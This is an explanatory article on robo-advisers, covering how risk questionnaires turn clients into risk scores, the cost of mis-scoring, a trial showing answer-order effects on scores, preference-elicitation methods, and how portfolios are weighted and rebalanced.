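# Robo-advisers and their clients: a decade of evidence on delegating money decisions to algorithms, and its lessons for AI agents

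## What a robo-adviser does and what the client hands over

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses an algorithm to recommend an investment portfolio, and usually to manage it, with little or no human contact. The client answers questions, the service uses the answers to choose a mix of funds, and software then places the trades. Start-ups introduced robo-advisers to the American public around 2010. Banks, brokers and fund companies soon built or bought their own, and millions of people now invest savings through them.

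Each of those clients has given standing permission for a firm to make decisions about money they may need for a house or retirement. The firm, or operator, writes the rules the software follows and also earns money from the account.

### One client, from questionnaire to fee

Wealthfront, a Californian company, is a convenient example because *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) uses its account records and describes in some detail how its basic product worked in the mid-2010s.

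A new client fills out a questionnaire about age, income, liquid assets (cash, savings, funds, retirement accounts and publicly traded stocks), some demographic background, and what they would do in a few hypothetical investment situations. From the answers, software assigns one of 20 risk tolerance scores, ranging from 0.5 to 10 in half-point steps. Each score corresponds to exactly one portfolio.

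The score determines how the client's portfolio trades off expected return against volatility. Expected return is the average of the returns an investment might produce, weighted by how likely each one is. Volatility is how far the actual return tends to stray from that average. An investment with equal odds of gaining 20 percent or losing 8 percent in a year has an expected return of 6 percent and a volatility of 14 percentage points. A savings account that pays 3 percent has a lower expected return and almost no volatility. As a rule, investors who already hold a well-spread portfolio can get more expected return only by accepting more volatility, and a client with a high score gets more of both.

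Wealthfront's portfolio consisted of ten index funds, all of them exchange-traded funds, which investors buy and sell like shares. An index fund holds all or most of the securities on a published list, such as the whole US stock market, and aims to match the list's performance. Its managers don't try to pick the best performers, which keeps it cheap. Four of the funds tracked stock indexes, four tracked bond indexes, and one each covered real estate and commodities. An optimization program set the weights, with the client's score as an input. Reher and Sokolinski emphasize that the operator selects and runs the portfolio rather than recommending one, and that the client has little say in the allocation.

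The work then continues for as long as the account is open, because prices move and the mix drifts away from its target. If the $50,000 were in a simpler portfolio of 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds, and stocks rose by a quarter while bonds stayed flat, the account would be worth $57,500 and stocks would make up just over 65 percent of it. The client would then be running more risk than the score called for. Rebalancing restores the split, in this case by selling $3,000 of stock funds and buying bond funds with the money. Vanguard's service rebalances when an allocation drifts by more than 5 percentage points, according to the *2025 Robo-Advisor Report* (2025), a comparison of 16 US services by the investment research firm Morningstar. Wealthfront tried first to buy more of any underweight holding with dividends and new deposits, because selling at a profit in a taxable account brings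 a tax bill, according to Fisch, Labouré and Turner's *The Emergence of the Robo-advisor* (2018).

For this service, Wealthfront charged nothing on accounts under $10,000 and 0.25 percent a year on larger ones. Fisch and colleagues calculate that a $50,000 account would cost $125 a year at Betterment, Wealthfront's oldest rival, and $500 with a traditional adviser who charges 1 percent. The funds in the portfolio cost extra, which adds 0.09 to 0.12 percent at Betterment. Typical prices have hardly changed since. Morningstar found a median advisory fee of 0.25 percent, although the most expensive service, Titan, cost 1.87 percent on a $15,000 account.

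The client's one remaining task, which is easy to miss, is to update their risk level when their circumstances change. The typical portfolio keeps a fixed split of stocks and bonds, so a client who loses a job or nears retirement has to retake the questionnaire or choose a different risk level. Betterment and Fidelity prompt clients to retake the questionnaire at least once a year, and a few services shift toward bonds automatically as a goal approaches. Some operators also limit how far a client can depart from the assigned portfolio. E-Trade, for example, lets a client move only one step up or down the risk scale.

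### Recommending, managing and hybrids

Wealthfront is only one kind of robo-adviser. In their survey *Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto and Rossi (2020) distinguish services by how personal the advice is, how much the investor takes part, whether the investor can override the algorithm, and whether the investor can talk to a person.

Some tools only recommend trades. One that D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied works out a better mix of stocks for customers of a large Indian brokerage and lists the trades needed to reach it. The investor can change the plan, and nothing happens until they click to approve it. Wealthfront and Betterment ask clients to approve only the initial plan, then trade without further input. D'Acunto and Rossi think "robo-managers" would be a more accurate name for these services. Approving every trade keeps the client in control but takes time and attention, which many people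 sign up to save.

With a hybrid robo-adviser, the algorithm still does most of the work of building the portfolio, but a human adviser talks to the client at sign-up and when large questions come up. At Vanguard's hybrid service, that adviser can also manually override some of the algorithm's allocations. D'Acunto and Rossi consider human advisers crucial for planning tasks that are hard to automate, such as opening a college fund, and for keeping frightened clients invested when markets fall. Hybrids usually require a larger minimum investment. Vanguard's minimum is $50,000 for its hybrid service and $100 for its automated one.

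By January 2025 hybrid services had become the norm, and Morningstar counted only one service that offered no human advice. But Nasr (2026), in *The Largest Robo-Advisors by AUM (2026)*, reports that Schwab, one of the largest US brokers, closed its hybrid tier in early 2026 and moved the clients to its standard automated service. The hybrid tier had given them unlimited access to certified financial planners.

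### Growth since 2008

The Nobel laureate William Sharpe founded Financial Engines, the forerunner of these services, in 1996. According to Morningstar's *2023 Robo-Advisor Landscape* (2023), it began by giving online recommendations that investors had to carry out themselves, and became fully a robo-adviser only when it started managing their money by computer. Wealthfront and Betterment were both founded in 2008, but neither advised ordinary investors until 2010. Wealthfront began as KaChing, a company with human advisers, and its founders changed course when they saw that software could lower the cost enough to serve people with modest savings.

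Imitators followed quickly. Fisch and colleagues cite a count of 22 new US robo-advisers in 2014 and 44 in 2015. Vanguard and Schwab entered in 2015 and were immediately bigger than Wealthfront because they transferred assets from services they already ran. Reher and Sokolinski put the assets of the five largest US services at $30.4 billion in 2015 and $283 billion in 2020. Some of the 2015 money had only moved between programs within the same company, so the total is a loose measure of how many people had chosen an algorithm over a person.

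Robo-advisers manage less money than forecasters expected. The predictions that Fisch and colleagues collected in 2018 ranged from $0.82 trillion to $8.1 trillion in worldwide assets. Morningstar's estimate for 2024 was $634 billion to $754 billion, about 2 percent of the $36.8 trillion held by Americans with between $100,000 and $5 million. Several large firms have closed or sold their robo-advisers, including J.P. Morgan, which shut its US service in December 2023, and Goldman Sachs, which sold its service to Betterment in April 2024.

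The survivors have kept growing, but some of their published totals include more than robo-advice. *Wealthfront Adds $532 Million in September Net Deposits* (Lambe, 2026) reports that Wealthfront, which now trades on the Nasdaq, ended September 2026 with $100.5 billion on its platform, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Of the $99.0 billion it held in July, Nasr notes, $44.9 billion was in cash products and $54.1 billion in advisory accounts. Betterment is larger in advisory assets, with more than $70 billion under management in May 2026. Vanguard leads with $344.6 billion at the end of 2025, but that sum combines its automated and hybrid services, and Vanguard had authority to trade without asking the client over only $120.7 billion of it. The last figure it gave for the automated service alone was a little over $19 billion, in June 2024. In Canada, Wealthsimple (2026) reported 169.2 billion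 Canadian dollars and 3.8 million clients at the end of September 2026 for its whole platform, including customers who pick their own investments.

### What human advisers did badly

Robo-advisers entered a market with known faults, and their record should be compared with that market. The most obvious complaints were about price and access. Human advisers in the US generally charged 1 to 2 percent of assets a year, might require a minimum of $100,000 or more, and could look after perhaps 75 to 100 clients each. Betterment, a robo-adviser, had about 1,500 clients per employee, according to Fisch and colleagues.

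The advice itself was also open to doubt. D'Acunto and Rossi cite research by Hackethal, Haliassos and Jappelli (2011), who found that advised accounts did worse than unadvised ones, largely because the advised accounts traded more often and each trade produced a commission. Other researchers found that some advisers recommended inferior products that paid them better, or went along with clients' mistaken beliefs instead of correcting them. In Canada, Foerster and colleagues (2017) found that advisers tended to recommend the same portfolio to everyone, regardless of clients' tolerance for risk, and that an adviser's own portfolio was often the best predictor of a client's.

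Linnainmaa and colleagues (2018) found that advisers made the same mistakes in their own accounts as in their clients', which suggests that greed doesn't explain all bad advice. An adviser who does this is wrong but sincere, so a ban on commissions would not help the client much.

Ignorance is only part of the reason people still hire advisers. Surveyed clients say they want peace of mind and an expert's opinion as much as higher returns. Some evidence suggests that clients who trust their adviser take more risk and earn more for it, although not enough to cover the fees. Most did not know how much they were paying. Fisch and colleagues cite a finding that people who have consulted a financial planner tend to have more wealth, but wealthier people may be more likely to consult one.

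Software that applies one rule to every account removes the effect of an individual adviser's habits. If the operator charges a flat percentage, there is also no incentive to trade for commission. But people still write the rule, and any error in it, or tilt toward the operator's own products, affects every client with the same score. A bad human adviser could harm at most a hundred or so clients.

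### Why delegation creates an alignment problem

A client who signs up wants the operator to do what the client would do with more time and knowledge. The first obstacle is elicitation, or finding out what the client wants and can bear. D'Acunto and Rossi observe that the questionnaires typically leave out non-financial investments and large coming expenses such as a child's college education. They consider it an open question whether people with little financial knowledge can give good information by choosing from fixed categories, with nobody to interpret their answers. The service may also have data on only one of the client's accounts and none of a spouse's. A human adviser may lack the same information, but may notice a remark and ask about it.

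The client also has trouble judging the quality of the work from returns. Take the investment described earlier, with an expected return of 6 percent and a volatility of 14 points. If one year's result does not affect the next, the average over ten years still has a typical error of 14/√10, or about 4.4 points. A flaw that costs the client one point a year is too small to detect against that error. Comparing the account with a similar mix of index funds would remove most of the random variation, but the client would have to know which mix is right, which is what they were paying to find out. Some operators disclose too little to make even this comparison practical. Morningstar reports that UBS did not disclose which funds its service used, or even the basic allocation of its five portfolios.

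An outside examiner is in a better position than the client to check a robo-adviser's advice. Fisch and colleagues point out that nobody can listen to every private conversation between advisers and clients, but it is at least feasible to evaluate the advice a computer model gives. Automation may therefore make supervision easier even where it doesn't help clients check the advice themselves.

The operator may also have a conflict of interest, meaning that it earns more if the client does worse, or might. A percentage fee gives the operator a reason to help the account grow, but also a reason to persuade a client to move a pension out of an employer's plan, which in a large company may well be cheaper. The fee is often not the operator's main income. Wealthfront's 2025 filing for its stock market listing, summarized in American Banker's *Wealthfront plans an IPO. A US shutdown may get in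 the way*, showed 76 percent of revenue coming from cash management and 24 percent from investment advice. Clients choose to open those cash accounts separately, so this doesn't prove a conflict. Cash inside the managed portfolio raises more concern, and Schwab paid $187 million in a case over how it had disclosed its use of cash there.

The main legal protection for clients is fiduciary duty, an adviser's obligation to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. In the US it applies to both robo-advisers and human advisers, since both must register under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Brokers were long held to a different standard, suitability, which requires a recommendation to fit the client's goals, finances and tolerance for loss. For recommendations to ordinary customers, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest replaced suitability in June 2020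 with a duty to act in the customer's best interest.

Fiduciary duty is weaker in practice than it sounds. A contract can modify what the duty requires, and US law permits an adviser to have a conflict of interest if the adviser discloses it. The client then has to read the disclosure and discount the advice accordingly. In an experiment by Cain and colleagues (2005), which Fisch and colleagues cite, people generally did not discount biased advice as much as they should have. Disclosure may also backfire, because some clients take an adviser's admission of a conflict as a sign of honesty.

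## How a questionnaire turns a person into a risk score

To choose a portfolio, a robo-adviser needs an estimate of the client's risk aversion, which is how much expected return the client would give up to avoid uncertainty. Economists write risk aversion as a number, γ (gamma), which is higher for more cautious people. Hardly anyone could state their own γ, so operators infer it from the client's questionnaire answers.

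### From answers to a category

*FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, used by an unnamed Chinese robo-adviser with about 150,000 clients in 2024. A new client answers 11 multiple-choice questions about investment knowledge, how long they expect to stay invested, age, family income, family assets, years of experience, the kind of investment they mostly hold, their preferred balance of return and loss, their main source of income, debts, and credit record. The software gives each answer points, adds them up to a total between 18 and 89, and uses the total to place the client in one of five categories.

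| Category | Risk score | Clients in the trial described below |
|---|---|---|
| C1 (most cautious) | 18–19 | 239 |
| C2 | 20–28 | 3 |
| C3 | 29–38 | 18 |
| C4 | 39–68 | 3,149 |
| C5 (least cautious) | 69–89 | 3,732 |

A client who prefers a 4 percent return with no possible loss of principal goes into C1 whatever the other ten answers are. This rule probably accounts for nearly everyone in C1, since the C1 band starts at the lowest possible score and is only two points wide. C2 and C3 are almost empty, and 96 percent of clients are in the top two categories. So for most people, the 11 questions determine only whether they score above or below 69.

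Only one question asks directly how large a loss the client would accept. Most of the others concern experience or capacity for risk, which is how much a person could lose without serious harm to their plans. Because the software adds up the points, a nervous client with a high income and long experience can get the same score as a bold client with neither. The mix of questions varies by operator. Lai and Chow (2023), in *An Evaluation of Robo-Advisor Risk Assessment Questionnaires in Selected Asia Pacific Economies*, sorted the questions of 30 services and found more about tolerance for risk than about capacity.

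In a 2017 article summarized in Johnson's *Individualization of Robo-Advice* (2017), Faloon and Scherer found two kinds of questionnaire, which differ in how they weight the client's answers. In the first, someone at the firm invents the weights, often considering how a court would view the recommendation if the client sued. The second is based on economics. The software estimates the present value of the client's future savings, assumes the client will need 80 percent of their working income in retirement, and picks a portfolio to close the gap. Even in the second kind, most of the inputs apart from age and after-tax income were generic.

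### What a wrong score costs

Portfolio theory gives a way to judge how much accuracy matters. Suppose a client can hold only a broad stock fund and a safe asset. Stocks have expected return μ and volatility σ, the safe asset pays r, and the client puts a share w of the money in stocks. The usual method, called mean-variance optimization, values a portfolio at its expected return minus a penalty for risk:

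r + w(μ − r) − ½γσ²w²

According to Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising: Learning Investors' Risk Preferences via Portfolio Choices*, this is the most popular framework among robo-advisers. As w rises, the expected return grows in a straight line but the penalty grows with the square of w. The two balance at the best share, w*:

w* = (μ − r)/(γσ²)

Substituting this back into the first expression gives the yearly cost of holding any other share:

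½γσ²(w − w*)²

If stocks return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 16 percent, a client whose true γ is 6 should hold 0.05/(6 × 0.0256), or about 33 percent, in stocks. If the questionnaire puts the client at γ = 3, the share doubles to 65 percent. This error costs the client about 0.8 percent of the account a year, more than three times the typical advisory fee of 0.25 percent. On a $50,000 account, that is about $400 a year, against a fee of $125.

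The client won't see this cost on a statement, because the riskier account will on average grow faster, by about 1.6 points a year. The 0.8 percent is the amount by which the added risk outweighs the added return for this person, and a client who understood the situation would pay that much each year to be moved back. At exactly twice the right share of stocks, the penalty cancels the entire benefit of owning them, and the client would be equally well off with all the money in the safe asset.

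The cost also depends on the direction and size of the error. A client whose true γ is 3 but who gets the portfolio for γ = 6 loses about 0.4 percent a year, half as much as a γ = 6 client who gets the portfolio for γ = 3. Small errors cost little because the loss grows with the square of the gap between the client's stock share and the right one. For the γ = 6 client, a gap of 10 points costs less than 0.08 percent a year. A questionnaire can therefore be quite crude and still work, as long as large errors are rare.

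These figures depend on the assumed return and volatility, which nobody knows precisely. The formula also treats the account as the client's only wealth, though most people have other wealth.

### Which answers change the portfolio

Between April and June 2016, Tertilt and Scholz tested the questionnaires of seven German, three British and three American robo-advisers by filling them in repeatedly with different answers and recording the resulting portfolios. *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Ross, 2019) summarizes the results. Some services asked questions that had no effect on the client's risk assessment. Most of the questionnaires also fell short of the usual standard for internal consistency, the degree to which answers to questions meant to measure the same trait agree. The services tended to ask fewer questions than human advisers, presumably so that people would finish.

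Tertilt and Scholz looked at each question separately and tried a limited set of answers. For *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*, Scherer and Lehner (2022) wrote software that completed the questionnaires of 16 German services in June 2021. These services held roughly three quarters of the money in the German robo-adviser market. The software recorded about 243,000 combinations of answers, each with the portfolio the service recommended for it.

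For each service, Scherer and Lehner fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the recommended share of risky assets from the answers. They then scrambled the answers to one question and measured how much worse the predictions became. If the predictions were almost as good as before, the question hardly mattered to the recommendation.

Questions about risk aversion came first at 12 of the 16 services. More risk-averse answers always led to fewer risky assets, and a longer time horizon generally led to more. At 13 services, using more than three questions added almost no accuracy. The clearest exception was Navigator, from the private bank M.M. Warburg, where the three most important answers explained 58 percent of the variation in recommendations and all nine explained 78 percent. Ginmon and Solidvest each collected eight pieces of information, but risk aversion completely explained their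 recommendations, and the other seven answers had no influence on the portfolio.

The only question common to all 16 services was how much the client wanted to invest. The amount doesn't matter in the standard model, because w* is a share and is the same for $5,000 as for $500,000. It also had little influence on the services' recommendations.

Three services gave the most weight to investment experience, although portfolio theory offers weak support for doing so. Scherer and Lehner attribute this to European rules that require firms to ask about knowledge and experience, and to official guidance that treats inexperience combined with an aggressive attitude to risk as a contradiction to resolve. They think the operators know the theory and are protecting themselves.

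Twelve services had ten portfolios or fewer, and Solidvest had three. Scherer and Lehner see this as evidence that customization is mostly superficial. But having so few portfolios may not cost clients much. With ten portfolios spaced evenly from no stocks to all stocks, nobody would be more than about 6 percentage points from their ideal share of stocks, and by the formula above the γ = 6 client would lose at most 0.02 percent a year.

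Gaps at the ends of the range cost clients more. The most cautious portfolio at Growney held 30 percent in risky assets, while Cominvest's held none. A client who should have 15 percent in stocks would lose almost 0.4 percent a year at Growney, even if the questionnaire measured them perfectly. The riskiest portfolio held 63 percent in risky assets at Navigator and 100 percent at five other services. Two services will therefore often recommend quite different portfolios to the same person, and Scherer and Lehner think that in most cases the services could not agree, because the portfolios they offer do not overlap enough.

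A more basic omission is the client's other wealth. Scherer and Lehner give the example of a young, highly risk-averse government employee whose future salary makes up about 90 percent of their wealth and is nearly as safe as a government bond. Putting the whole account into stocks would put only about 10 percent of total wealth at risk, so an all-stock portfolio could be right for this person. None of the services collected enough information to reach that conclusion. They may not want to, since a client who had asked for safety and then lost a third of the account would be unlikely to accept the explanation, and a judge might not accept it either.

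Still, the software does at least respond to what clients enter. Their answers explained about 82 percent of the variation in recommendations at the average German service. Scherer and Lehner cite the finding by Foerster and colleagues that client characteristics explained only 12 percent of the variation in advice from Canadian human advisers. The true difference may be smaller, because the first figure comes from simulated clients of a single firm at a time and the second from real clients of many advisers.

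These audits tested what the software did with an answer, but could not test whether the answer described the person accurately. Older studies give reason to doubt that it does. Alsabah and colleagues cite Yook and Everett (2003), who gave the same investors six standard risk questionnaires and found low correlations between the results. They also cite Holt and Laury (2002), who found that people take more risk with hypothetical money than with real money.

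### The order of the options

Psychologists have long known that people tend to choose options near the top of a list. Yan and colleagues tested whether this affects robo-advice, first in a survey of American investors and then in a trial on the live Chinese service. Their work is the best available evidence on how a questionnaire's design changes what clients do with their money.

The survey went to members of the American Association of Individual Investors in the last week of October 2020, and 3,146 people replied. About 92 percent of them had invested for more than 20 years, and the association's typical member has a portfolio of over $1 million. Everyone got the same 17 questions in the same order, but a random half saw the answer options for each question in reverse.

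Respondents answered a question that robo-advisers often use, about how large a fall in a $100,000 portfolio they could tolerate over a year. The options were 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. When 10 percent was at the top of the list, 28 percent of respondents chose the 40 percent loss, compared with 39 percent when 40 percent was at the top. On another common question, about investment horizon, 35 percent of respondents chose the longest option, "beyond my lifespan", when it was at the bottom of the list, and 50 percent chose it when it was at the top.

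Yan and colleagues converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 100 to compare questions. Reversing the order of the options moved the average answer by 10.7 points for investment horizon and 9.1 for tolerance of loss, the two questions that robo-advisers rely on most. No other question moved by more than 4.3 points, and answers to factual questions, such as age and education, barely moved.

They favor anchoring as the explanation, meaning that people start from the first option they read and adjust too little. If people instead read down the list and stopped at the first acceptable option, the effect should be stronger among those who rush. The reported effect is stronger among slower respondents, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. When the coefficients in the regression are added up, reversing the order of the options moved answers to opinion questions by about 3.8 points in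 the faster half of respondents and 4.4 points in the slower half.

Survey respondents may have been careless because nothing depended on their answers, but in the trial the answers determined what clients could buy. Between October and December 2024, the Chinese service gave new clients the 11-question form. The options ran from cautious to bold for clients with even account numbers and from bold to cautious for those with odd ones. The service also invited 10,000 existing clients to retake the form under the same rule, and 5,818 did, which together with 1,323 new clients made a sample of 7,141. Yan and colleagues collected their records on April 1, 2025.

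| | Cautious options first | Bold options first |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 3,542 | 3,599 |
| Average risk score | 65.2 | 68.5 |
| In the lowest category, C1 | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| In the highest category, C5 | 47.9% | 56.5% |
| Bought a robo-advised product | 25.7% | 23.2% |
| Average purchase, buyers only | RMB 25,700 | RMB 30,140 |

Reversing the order of the options raised the average score by 3.35 points, with a standard error of 0.31, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Among 3,142 clients who joined after the trial and all got the same version, scores did not differ between odd and even account numbers. Because many clients scored close to 69, where C5 begins, this small shift on a scale of 18 to 89 raised the share of clients in C5 by almost 9 percentage points.

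The category limits what a client can buy. The service rates its products by risk from R1 to R5, and a C4 client who tries to buy an R5 product must first retake the questionnaire and reach C5. Yan and colleagues point out in slides from May 2026 that C1 clients cannot buy stocks, so the order of the options determined whether about 2.3 percent of clients had access to the stock market through the service.

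Their data contain another large shift, which they do not discuss. Existing clients' average score rose from about 50 before the trial to 68 after they retook the form. This rise was more than five times the effect of reversing the options, and it occurred in both groups. The form may have changed, markets may have made people bolder, or clients may have learned that a higher score gives them access to more products. Repetition could also have contributed. Sohn (2019), in *Understanding the order effect in eliciting risk aversion*, used an Indonesian survey of some 29,000 people that randomized the order of two sets of risk questions, and found that people gave bolder answers to whichever set came second. If a second attempt makes people bolder, the annual retakes that some American operators encourage would bias scores upward.

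### From the score to the money

The evidence that the order changed investments is weaker than the evidence that it changed scores. The service offers three automated strategies, Aggressive (47 percent in stocks), Balanced (33 percent) and Stable (24 percent). Clients can pick any of them, but a C5 client's report opens by calling the client "Aggressive", and a C4 client who selects the Aggressive strategy gets a warning. Clients must approve each trade but cannot alter it.

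Among the 1,746 people who bought into a strategy during the trial, those who had seen the bold options first put RMB 3,280 more into Aggressive, about 12 percent of the average purchase. The standard error is 1,660, so the difference is barely significant by the usual statistical test. People who saw the bold options first were also 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy any strategy. Yan and colleagues suspect that the inflated scores steered some people toward a strategy they found too risky, so they bought nothing.

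The second result makes the first harder to interpret. If the reversed form drove away some of the more cautious buyers, the remaining buyers would have favored Aggressive anyway, and the RMB 3,280 would partly reflect who stayed rather than a change in what each person bought. Across everyone in the trial, including those who bought nothing, average purchases of the strategies were similar, at about RMB 6,600 and RMB 7,000. Only 12 of the 1,746 buyers were new clients, so the trial also provides little evidence about the first portfolio a newcomer chooses.

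The effects went in the same direction but were weaker for products that clients pick themselves, such as mutual funds. Yan and colleagues expected this, because the client makes more of the decision.

Suppose the Balanced strategy, with 33 percent in stocks, is right for a client, but the order of the options moves them to Aggressive, with 47 percent. Under the earlier assumptions, this shift would cost the client about 0.15 percent a year, which is worth avoiding but less than the typical fee. It would happen to fewer than one client in ten. The mistake is serious mainly because it always moves clients in the same direction.

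Yan and colleagues expect a stronger effect in the United States, where services such as Wealthfront trade without further approval, which is plausible but untested. The effect also depends on how many risk categories a service uses. With five broad categories, most clients see no change, but those near a cutoff see a large one. With Wealthfront's 20 narrow steps, more clients would move, but by less. Because the harm grows with the square of the error, many small errors would do less harm than a few big ones.

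They mainly worry that an operator that earns more from risky products could deliberately list the bold options first. Its records would then show that clients had asked for risk. They present no evidence that any operator has done this, but a client would have no way of noticing, and an examiner who checked only whether portfolios matched scores would find nothing wrong.

It is unknown whether the affected clients got worse results. The trial's public registration, *Response-Order Effects in a Financial Market* (Yan, 2024), listed investment returns among the outcomes the team ultimately hoped to measure. The paper leaves them to future work because returns vary so much that a useful comparison would require a much longer trial.

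As an inexpensive fix, Yan and colleagues suggest that operators ask two questions about risk tolerance, one with the boldest option at the top and the other with it at the bottom, and average the results. The two biases should roughly cancel. Randomizing the order of the options across clients would give an accurate average for the whole population, but each individual's score would still be off. Yan and colleagues have not tested their proposal on clients, but any operator could do so with the same kind of trial.

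### Learning from choices

Several researchers would rather estimate risk aversion from clients' choices, or from repeated contact with them, than from a single questionnaire. So far they have supported this approach with mathematical proofs and simulated clients, but no field trials.

Alsabah and colleagues designed software that, each month, either invests on its own using its current estimate of the client's risk aversion or asks the client to choose a portfolio. They value the time the client spends on each request at one hour of pay at the median US household income, or 0.08 percent of an average account of $37,500. When the client chooses, the software uses the formula for w* in reverse to find the γ implied by the chosen stock share. It averages these values separately for low-, medium- and high-volatility markets, because people's caution changes with conditions. After a set number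 of requests in one kind of market, it stops asking in those conditions and invests on its own.

The number of requests depends on how consistent the client is. Alsabah and colleagues prove that it never has to exceed

1 + 4s²/(δξ²)

where s² is the variance of the client's mistakes, ξ is the gap between neighboring values of risk aversion that the software tries to tell apart, and δ is the accepted chance of settling on the wrong value. In their main example, the client's choices can stray by up to 3 in either direction on a scale that runs from 2.2 to 8.3 in steps of 0.1. (Their scale uses half of γ.) For 90 percent confidence, the limit comes to about 12,400 requests, or a thousand years of monthly questions.

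They describe the limit as very conservative, and the target is also stricter than a client needs. After 12 choices in one kind of market, the average would typically be within about 0.5 of the true γ, or a tenth of a mid-range value. An error of that size would move a 33 percent stock share by some 3 points, at a cost of less than 0.01 percent a year. In their simulations, the software did better than a client deciding alone because averaging removed much of the client's inconsistency. This held even when they assumed the client's time was free.

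This assumes that the client's mistakes average out to zero. The Chinese trial is evidence against that, since the order of the options pushed people in one direction, and a menu of portfolios also has an order. Alsabah and colleagues say their analysis extends easily to clients who consistently err in one direction. But correcting the error would require knowing its size, which repeated questions with the same layout would not reveal.

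In *Personalized Robo-Advising*, Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019) study how often a service should contact its clients when one such bias affects their answers. In their model, true risk aversion changes with age, personal events and the economy. If the service rarely asks, its estimate goes out of date. If it asks often, the estimate reflects the client's mood, because people feel bolder after a good month and more fearful after a bad one. They prove that one frequency of contact minimizes the gap between estimated and true risk aversion. The best interval is longer for clients who react strongly to recent returns and shorter for those whose circumstances change quickly.

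Some operators already limit how often clients can change their risk scores. Capponi and colleagues quote Wealthfront's rule of one change a month and its advice that anyone who attempts more than three in a year should try another investment manager. They also calculate that clients who cut their stock holdings in recessions get a lower Sharpe ratio (the return above the safe rate divided by volatility), and they suggest holding the mix of investments steady through the business cycle as a reasonable compromise. A service that does this is deciding which of its clients' wishes to act on, as well as measuring them.

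Other proposals change the question. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) describes a service that shows the client two options at each visit and asks which is better. The service keeps the set of all preferences consistent with the client's past choices and uses it to generate the next pair. It bases the portfolio on one representative preference from the set.

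In *PreFER*, Wang and Wong (2026) have the client judge one proposal at a time. The software guesses a value of γ and works out the matching investment, which it can present as possible gains and losses with their probabilities. The client either accepts the proposal or scores it and says whether it is too cautious or too aggressive. In their model, the score falls steadily as the guess moves away from the client's true γ, so the software can infer γ from the score. It also needs the direction, because a guess that is too high can earn the same score as one that is too low.

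One round would be enough if the client scored perfectly, but when scores are noisy, the software averages the implied values and tries again until the client's score passes a threshold. Wang and Wong prove that the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, and that the chance of an acceptable proposal approaches 100%. The client can respond with a slider or a rough rating and never has to compare a whole menu.

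Showing clients one proposal at a time removes the advantage of being at the top of a list. Anchoring could easily return, though, because the first thing the client sees is now the software's guess. A client who starts from an aggressive proposal might stop at a bolder portfolio than one who starts from a cautious proposal. Wang and Wong rule this out by assuming that errors in the client's feedback average to zero. An operator could check for anchoring by randomly splitting new clients into two halves, giving each half a different opening proposal, and comparing the portfolios where they stop.

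## How the portfolio is built and what it did for clients

The operator builds a set of portfolios and uses risk scores to match clients to them. For each portfolio, it chooses funds, decides how much of each to hold, and writes rules for changing the mix as clients age and markets move. Researchers have studied how these portfolios affected clients of five firms in four countries. The findings are mostly favorable, but the size of the benefit depends on what clients would otherwise have done with the money, which is hard to know.

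### Choosing funds and setting weights

Most robo-advisers fill their portfolios with cheap index funds, according to Morningstar's *Are Robo-Advisors Still Worth It?*. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) found that clients of Vanguard's hybrid service held 72 percent of their money in four kinds of fund: 28 percent in US stock index funds, 18 percent in foreign stock funds, 15 percent in US bond funds and 11 percent in foreign bond funds. Some services leave more of the choice of funds to the client. *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes one at a German bank that makes each client choose between index funds, actively managed funds and a mixture. It then ranks the funds by annual cost, so the bank's own funds get no special treatment.

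The next step is to set a target weight for each fund. The usual method extends the stock-share formula in the previous section to many assets. A program searches for the list of weights, w, that gives the highest value of

w′μ − ½γw′Σw

Here μ lists each fund's expected return above the safe rate, and Σ is a table of how much each fund's return varies and how closely each pair of funds moves together. The second term is still the penalty for risk. It is smaller when the funds do not all fall at once, which is the main reason to hold several.

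An operator that uses ten funds, as Wealthfront does, has to estimate 10 expected returns, 10 volatilities and 45 correlations. Small errors in the expected returns can badly distort the portfolio. Suppose two stock funds each have a volatility of 16 percent, a correlation of 0.9 (1 would mean that they move in lockstep), and a true expected return 5 points above the safe rate. A client with γ = 6 should split the stock money equally between them. But if the operator overestimates one fund's return by one point, the program puts all the stock money into that fund. Even with 30 years of data, the estimated difference between the two funds' expected returns would typically be off by about 1.3 points.

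Operators therefore adjust their estimates before running the program. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) describes two common techniques. Shrinkage pulls extreme estimates toward a simpler pattern. The Black-Litterman method starts from the returns that would justify what investors as a whole already hold, and changes them only where the operator has a reason to. Betterment uses a modified version of Black-Litterman, and Wealthfront estimates volatility from both past prices and option prices. Operators usually keep the details secret.

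The Indian brokerage tool that D'Acunto and colleagues studied works with individual stocks, which makes its task harder. By default it looks for the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio, using three years of daily prices. A typical client held 12 stocks, and the tool could add up to 15 more. With all 15 added, it would have to estimate 378 variances and covariances from about 750 days of data. D'Acunto and colleagues warn that these estimates might be unstable and that the tool probably favors stocks that have recently done well.

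### Glide paths and rebalancing

A glide path is a schedule that lowers a portfolio's risk as the client ages or a goal approaches. The usual argument for one is that future pay, which could justify an all-stock account for the young government employee in the previous section, shrinks as retirement nears. Suppose a client's future pay is as safe as a bond, and the client wants 30 percent of total wealth, counting that pay, in stocks. At age 30, with $100,000 saved and future pay worth $400,000, the client should own $150,000 of stocks, which is more than the account holds, so the whole account goes into stocks. At 60, with $400,000 saved and future pay worth $100,000, the same $150,000 is only about 38 percent of the account.

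Vanguard's hybrid service uses each client's risk tolerance and time horizon to assign them one of five glide paths, which are schedules for gradually moving a portfolio from stocks to bonds. Betterment also offers glide paths, but most robo-advisers don't. A target-date fund applies the same idea in a single fund. The investor picks the fund labeled with their expected retirement year, and the manager makes the shift over time.

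Reher and Sokolinski found that Wealthfront puts a smaller share of older clients' portfolios in stocks and a larger share of wealthier clients', a pattern they call a "double glide path." They compared clients of different ages and wealth. An individual client would move along the path only if their risk score was kept up to date.

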